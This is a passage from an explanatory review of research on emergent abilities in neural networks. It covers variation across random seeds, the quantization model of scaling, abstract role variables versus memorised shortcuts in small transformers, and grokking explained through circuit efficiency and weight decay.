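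The main task was addition with the answer written from the last digit to the first, and with hints that marked which digits belong together. The models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers changed the model size by varying either the number of layers or the number of heads per layer, and at each size they trained 200 models from different random seeds. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one for runs that mostly failed and one for runs that mostly succeeded. As models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average and the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent mostly rose gradually.

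To see how this produces sudden curves, suppose a run scores either 0 or 90 per cent, and larger models score 90 more often.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90 per cent, which could come at any of the four steps between sizes. Most of the other possible curves go up and down. The average over many seeds rises steadily, even though no individual run scored 45 per cent.

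Averages can also create patterns that successful runs do not show. When models that had learned to count through up to 30 numbers had to continue to 60, their average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. Accuracy only improved among the runs that succeeded, but the average fell because fewer runs succeeded. In a test of English grammar with 80 seeds, the average jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent when the share of helpful training sentences reached 10 per cent, but some seeds still scored zero.

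The researchers lacked the resources to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero. With 10 per cent, the runs split into a cluster near zero and another scoring 25 per cent or higher. Above 20 per cent, all 80 seeds scored roughly 25 per cent or more. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the runs near zero had failed to give valid answers. Chance therefore mainly affected whether a model recovered the answer format, rather than whether it could reason.

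The clusters in the addition result concern only the extension to longer sums, because Zhao and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving on sums of familiar length. Exact-match scoring also exaggerates differences on answers this long. If errors are independent, raising accuracy per digit from 90 to 99 per cent raises the score on 40 digits from 1.5 to 67 per cent. They therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, and the clusters remained. But one confidently wrong digit dominates this score, so it behaves more like exact match than an average over digits would. The MMLU result is better evidence, because the loss on the answers also formed clusters, and a single group would produce such a result less than one time in a thousand. The general training loss of the same kind of model showed no clusters.

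The conjunction version of the hypothesis predicts clusters when researchers compare seeds, and scoring alone should not produce them. However, the clusters do not show how many parts an ability needs, because they would also appear if a single attention pattern were enough and it developed in only some runs.

### Skills in order of use

Differences between seeds don't explain why some abilities usually appear before others. In their explanation, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the main role to how often the text calls for each skill. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call *quanta*, and that a model has either learned a piece or not. Training picks up the most frequently used pieces first, and the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th piece helps with a share

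p_k = c / k^(α+1)

of all predictions, where α is a positive constant and c makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose a prediction has an average loss of b while its piece is missing and a once the model has learned it. After n pieces, the average loss is

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve c / k^(α+1) from n onwards, which is c / (α × n^α). The excess loss (the loss above the minimum, a) therefore shrinks as n^(−α). If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, so the excess loss shrinks as N^(−α).

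The exponent for training time is different. If the time needed to learn a piece is proportional to 1/p_k, so that pieces that are useful less often take longer, then the n-th piece is learned after a time proportional to n^(α+1). After S steps, the excess loss is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Pieces learned | Predictions that use the newest piece | Excess loss remaining | Training time |
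|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 39.2% | 1 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 13.5% | 16 |
| 8 | 0.95% | 7.1% | 64 |
| 16 | 0.24% | 3.7% | 256 |

Each piece appears suddenly, but the later ones are so rarely useful that the total loss looks smooth. Language models improve far more slowly than in this example. The researchers measured an exponent of 0.083 across six Pythia models, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by less than 6 per cent.

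Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies they set by a power law. Small networks learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least common, and the total loss followed a smooth power law. A smooth curve can therefore consist of many abrupt jumps. In the Pythia models, which were trained on ordinary text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. The researchers suppose that in the gradual cases many pieces contribute to one prediction, though they acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume learning is gradual. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

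The researchers looked for the pieces directly by grouping 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the model's weights in training. One group involved continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group size falls with rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which agrees with the prediction given an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But this is a weak test, because a slope of −1.24 corresponds to an α of 0.24, almost three times the measured 0.083. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps.

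In this account, abilities appear in turn, and a late one need not depend on any earlier one. If addition is one piece, doubling the share of sums in the training text should halve the time it takes to appear. The conceptual-threshold hypothesis predicts a smaller effect if addition also requires some other part that sums do not help to build. The two accounts would be hard to tell apart if some pieces could only be learned after others. Michaud and colleagues treat the pieces as independent but say that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic.

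### How much of the timing is chance

The theories of sparse attention and quanta contain no randomness, and both predict a definite time for each ability. Real runs vary around the predicted time, but perhaps less than the failures of individual seeds suggest. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models from nine additional seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes that Baherwani and colleagues studied. The phases of training were highly consistent across runs, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers in final accuracy. Models of every size began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 steps, around when other researchers have seen induction heads form.

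Individual answers differed between seeds much more than the averages did. At the end of training, two models of the same size with different seeds scored only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement must come from guesses on questions that neither model could answer, but it still fits the variation that Baherwani and colleagues found between prompts. Chance seems to affect which questions a model can answer at a given point more than how many it can answer.

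Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the seed affects how the training text is shuffled and packed together, as well as the starting weights, so one run may have been trained on useful examples earlier than another.

Some of the apparent chance in timing may be predictable from inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. A previous-token head typically formed 975 steps earlier, and the runs formed this head in almost the same order as they gained induction (rank correlation 0.977). In another language, where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the head also formed in all ten runs that could not learn induction. The head was therefore an early sign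 of the ability but not enough to produce it. This is a single-author preprint about very small models, and other researchers still need to repeat the experiments.

The results are consistent with a threshold in model size, but a lower one than the usual plots suggest. In their addition task, Zhao and colleagues found that highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer, which they interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Above that minimum, size changes the odds of success, and most seeds succeeded only in larger models.

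The chance that a model gains an ability also depends on training time, since a run that ends without the ability might have gained it with more steps. Suppose that, at one model size, half the runs still lacking an ability gain it in every 50,000 steps, and that at a smaller size this takes 200,000 steps. By the end of Pythia's 143,000 steps, 86 per cent of the larger models would have the ability and 39 per cent of the smaller ones. Neither size would be a threshold, and longer training would narrow the gap. In practice, a run that lacks the ability late in training may never gain it, because developers usually reduce the size of the weight updates towards the end.

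Researchers don't yet know how much of this applies to the arithmetic curves of 2022. GPT-3's jump at 13 billion parameters was measured on one model of each size, so nobody knows how many of ten such models would show the same jump. The largest models in van der Wal and colleagues' list of repeated training runs are ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and their checkpoints are not public.

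## What makes a model form an abstract variable instead of a shortcut

If the same few tokens recur in training, a model can learn to complete an ABA pattern by learning what to do with each token separately, without representing roles. This shortcut works as long as the test uses the same tokens. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 70B does represent roles separately from tokens, but studying a finished model can't show why it learned to do so. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch and varied their training data and architecture.

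### Swapping one role for another

Each prompt consisted of one complete three-token example and the first two tokens of another. In "dog cat dog sun hat", the rule is ABA, so the next token should be "sun". In "dog cat cat sun hat", the rule is ABB, so the next token should be "hat". The real prompts used arbitrary numbered tokens instead of words. The main model had the GPT-2-small architecture, with 12 layers and at least 86 million parameters.

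The two rules first differ at the third token. Li and Webb averaged the residual stream there over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The effects of individual tokens therefore cancel out, and the difference between the two averages, or *role vectors*, reflects the rule. The researchers then changed the stream on new ABA prompts, at every layer at once:

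new stream at the third token = old stream − ABA average + ABB average

If the model uses an abstract variable at this position, it should now answer "hat" to "dog cat dog sun hat", although the prompt is unchanged. The researchers made the opposite swap on ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of 400 test prompts on which the model gives the opposite rule's answer.

A high flip rate is strong evidence for an abstract variable, because it means a vector computed from other prompts controls the answer. A low flip rate is less conclusive, since the model might compute the rule at a position the swap doesn't affect.

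### More varied data

Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95 per cent accuracy. The two middle columns of the table can be calculated from the vocabulary size and the number of training prompts, which was 2 million.

| Tokens in the vocabulary | Possible three-token examples | Average appearances of each in training prompts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
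| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | Near 100% |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 0.01 | Near 100% |

The models with small vocabularies also solved new prompts, so ordinary accuracy did not show that they lacked the variable. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each possible example recurs often enough in training for a model to learn it as a separate case, but with 500 tokens the model has much less opportunity to do this, and a rule that covers all the examples becomes easier to learn.

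Using ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate at 100 tokens from 5 to 95 per cent. But the ten rules used five-token patterns such as ABCBA, so the examples also became longer and far more varied. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more rules from the effects of these other changes.

The flip rate also depended on the number of different training prompts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, it rose from near zero with 200 training prompts to 100 per cent with 100,000. The models trained on the fewest prompts had memorised them and failed on new ones.

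### When a token gives away its role

In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B. When this applied to the whole vocabulary, a model could recognise an ABA example from its third token alone, without comparing it with the first. As more tokens had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero, but accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed close to its maximum.

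A different behavioural test did expose the shortcut. It reversed the roles, so that tokens the model had seen only as A appeared as B and vice versa. Models with a vocabulary of 100 and completely fixed roles failed it. The flip rates in this experiment also come from reversed prompts, so they and the near-perfect accuracy were measured on different prompts. The 100-token model in the table is therefore cleaner evidence that good performance can hide which mechanism a model uses.

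Models with much larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when every token had a fixed role in training. They could also have used the shortcut, but that would have required learning the roles of thousands of tokens, whereas comparing two tokens works across the whole vocabulary.

### Models without attention, and a second task

Li and Webb's results suggest that a model can form roles without attention, although symbol abstraction heads use attention to find matching tokens. They first altered the transformer in three ways. Giving each position its own MLP weights, or using the same vector for queries, keys and values, left the flip rate at 100 per cent. Replacing the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small network lowered it to about 90 per cent. They then trained a plain MLP, which has no attention, on all the tokens at once. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five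 runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, twice as many as the transformer.

The MLP's task was easier than a language model's because each token always arrived in the same slot and the MLP never had to search a text for a match. The swap also changed the MLP's entire hidden state, whereas in the transformer it changed only the third token's state. The result shows that a network without attention can represent roles in a short prompt of fixed length, but it isn't evidence that an MLP could do so in ordinary text.

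A second task required the models to link entities to attributes. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the answer is "tall". Earlier research had found that language models mark an entity and its attribute with a shared internal label, called a binding ID. Li and Webb swapped the labels of the first and second pairs and counted how often the models gave the other entity's attribute.

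The flip rate was 23 per cent with only five tokens, which allow fewer than a thousand different prompts, and near 100 per cent with all larger vocabularies. When each token could be only an entity or only an attribute, the flip rate fell from 100 to 44 per cent. The fall was smaller than in the ABA task, perhaps because knowing which tokens are attributes is not enough to determine which attribute belongs to Bob. Both the transformer and an MLP reached 100 per cent when the data were varied.

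These models reproduced only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found in Llama-3.1 70B. They had symbol abstraction heads, which infer the rule from the example, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads to apply it. Instead, the residual stream at the last position recorded which query token had which role, and later layers rotated this information so that the right token became the output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their results explain what favours abstract roles in small models, but not what produces all three stages in a large one.

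### Generalising long after memorising

When Li and Webb kept training the small-vocabulary models long after accuracy had levelled off, the low flip rates rose sharply. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, this rise took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching high accuracy.

The delay resembles grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues first described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97, with a separate symbol for each number. It answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

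The amount of training data strongly affected the delay. On a task that combined rearrangements of five objects, the researchers varied the share of all possible problems used for training. When that share was around 25 to 30 per cent, lowering it by one percentage point increased the median time before the network generalised by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, lowering it by five points would make the wait five to eight times as long.

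Grokking networks only partly resemble Li and Webb's models. A grokking network fails on new problems until late in training, while Li and Webb's models already solved new prompts and later changed how they solved them. In both cases, though, training kept changing the network after it had apparently learned the task.

### Why the general solution can win

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the late change as a competition between two circuits. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the answer in general. Training with weight decay minimises

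total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can reduce the prediction loss by becoming more confident, which requires larger logits. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which the second term penalises. Training therefore favours the more *efficient* circuit, the one that produces the same logits with smaller weights.

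A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while a general circuit does not. If, for illustration, memorising added one unit of squared weight per example and the general circuit always needed 2,000 units, memorising would need less squared weight below 2,000 examples and more above. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one, or the network would use it from the start.

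Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113, the task whose circuit Nanda and colleagues had worked out.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only memorising becomes less efficient with more data | Compare networks trained on random answers with networks that use the general circuit | Confirmed, with large differences between seeds |
| A network that has grokked will lose the ability if it then trains on too little data ("ungrokking") | Continue training on a small part of the data | Test accuracy drops sharply to near zero below a certain amount |
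| The strength of weight decay does not affect that amount | Repeat with different strengths | The curves almost coincide |
| Close to the critical amount, a network may generalise only partly ("semi-grokking") | 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples | At least six clear cases |

Ungrokking is the most persuasive result because few other explanations predict it. It also matters for the conceptual-threshold hypothesis because the network began with every part it needed for the task, yet further training removed the ability. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, since the theory allows it but doesn't require it, and the researchers guess that many of those runs would have generalised fully with more training.

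### The dispute over weight decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account relies on weight decay, although networks can grok without it, as in Power and colleagues' million-step run. Li and Webb also trained their models without weight decay, so the account as it stands cannot explain the late rise in those models' flip rate. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent tends towards efficient circuits even without weight decay. Li and Webb did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might discourage memorising, but they did not test its effect.

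Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue more strongly that weight decay and shrinking weights are not the cause of generalisation. They used the output probabilities of a network that had grokked addition and subtraction modulo 113 to train a second network on the same operations modulo 107. The second network generalised from 20 per cent of the data, without weight decay and while its weights were growing. Networks trained only on the correct answers failed to generalise from that amount of data.

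This proves that shrinking weights are not necessary for generalisation. It is weaker evidence about what drives ordinary grokking, because the first network's probabilities gave the second one information that the correct answers do not contain. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a more direct counterexample from an experiment by Tanishq Kumar and others. Their network grokked modular addition without weight decay, and its weights grew as it did so.

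Weight decay has a large effect on when a network groks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths. No network grokked at 0.01 or below, or at 5.0. Every network grokked between 0.1 and 1.0, and the average time it took fell from 12,700 to 2,100 steps as weight decay increased across that range. The failures at low strengths may be partly due to the length of the runs, since a network that needs a million steps to grok would count as a failure in a shorter experiment.

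*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings by attributing grokking to the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay increases this ratio by shrinking the weights, but raising the learning rate has a similar effect. Weight decay would then be one way to speed up grokking, but not a requirement for it.

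### A race between two solutions

Unexpectedly, the delay was shorter in a smaller model, which took longer to learn the task but skipped the shortcut. Li and Webb repeated the 50-token experiment with a two-layer model of 0.53 million parameters. By the time it reached 95 per cent accuracy, its flip rate was already 96.2 per cent, compared with zero for the 12-layer model.

Li and Webb suggest that the model had no room for the shortcut, but a rough calculation makes this doubtful. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) estimates that small transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so this model could store about 416,000 bits. Recording which rule each of the 4,900 possible examples follows would take one bit per example, or 4,900 bits.

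Song and Ye's experiments suggest that memorisation speed matters rather than capacity. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo different primes, and separately measured how long each model took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Some small models generalised without any delay even though they had enough capacity to memorise the training set.

Larger models memorise and generalise faster, but size speeds up memorising much more. By one of Song and Ye's fitted formulas, a model needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise data that would fill half its capacity, while a model twice as large needs about 190 for the same data. Doubling the size cuts the time needed to generalise by only slightly more than half. Above some size, models therefore memorise first and generalise after a delay, which is known as grokking. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times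 were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), but was typically about 48 per cent higher.

If the same holds for ABA patterns, the large model used the shortcut first because the shortcut was quick to learn. This would also explain the effect of vocabulary size. With 500 tokens, the 12-layer model had ample room to memorize all 499,000 possible examples, but learning them one by one would have taken longer than learning to compare tokens.

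### Why ordinary text favours general solutions

Natural language has some of the variety that Li and Webb added by hand. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used pictures of handwritten characters to test which properties of data matter. Each training sequence showed eight pictures with their labels and then a ninth for the model to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or look for the character among the first eight pictures. The researchers then tested the model on new characters with random labels, where only looking at the earlier pictures would help.

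Models learned to use the earlier pictures only when the data were *bursty*, meaning a character tended to appear several times in one sequence, and also contained many rare characters. Performance on new characters improved as the number of characters in training rose from 100 to 1,600 to 12,800. It also improved when a character had several possible labels or varied more in appearance. These changes make labels harder to memorise or less useful once memorised.

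Most models that learned to use the context were poor at remembering labels, and vice versa. Models did both well when a character's frequency was proportional to 1/rank, so that the most common character appeared ten times as often as the tenth most common. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. The models could memorise the common characters, while the many rare ones made it worthwhile to use the context.

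Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than guessing on the new characters, even with the same data and number of parameters. Li and Webb's MLP succeeded without attention, but it received the whole prompt at once in fixed slots, so the two results are compatible. Varied data seems necessary in both studies, but how much the architecture matters depends on the task.

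### In what sense this is a threshold

The flip rate rises from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as the vocabulary grows from 100 to 500 tokens. This looks like a threshold, but Li and Webb tested no sizes in between, so it is unclear how abrupt the change is. A shortcut could solve the ordinary test, and accuracy on it was high on both sides of the change. The third premise of the conceptual-threshold hypothesis, that performance stays near the floor until the necessary parts are present, is therefore false for that test. The premise is more plausible for tests on which the shortcut fails, such as the one with reversed roles.

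The threshold is also not fixed. With 50 tokens, the large model crossed it only after more training, while the small model had crossed it by the time it learned the task. More training can also have the opposite effect. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained models on sequences from a fixed number of random processes, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A model could either recognise a process it had memorised or estimate the probabilities from the current sequence, which also works for new processes.

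There is evidence of two thresholds in the number of processes. Below the first, memorising developed faster than the general solution. Between the two, the general solution appeared first, but memorising replaced it as training continued. Above the second, the general solution seemed to be permanent, probably because the model could not store and retrieve so many processes reliably. The first threshold therefore depends on the speed of learning, and the second on what the model can represent.

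*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such reversals as a trade-off between how well a solution predicts the training data and how simple it is. Recognising a memorised process gives better predictions than estimating it from a short sequence, so with enough training the model adopts the more complex solution. For ABA patterns, the shortcut predicts no better than comparing tokens, which already gives the right answer every time, so longer training can favour the simpler rule.

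The model size at which abstract rules first appear therefore depends on the training data and the length of training. More varied text could lower that size, and a larger model trained on repetitive text could score well for a long time before it formed an abstract variable.
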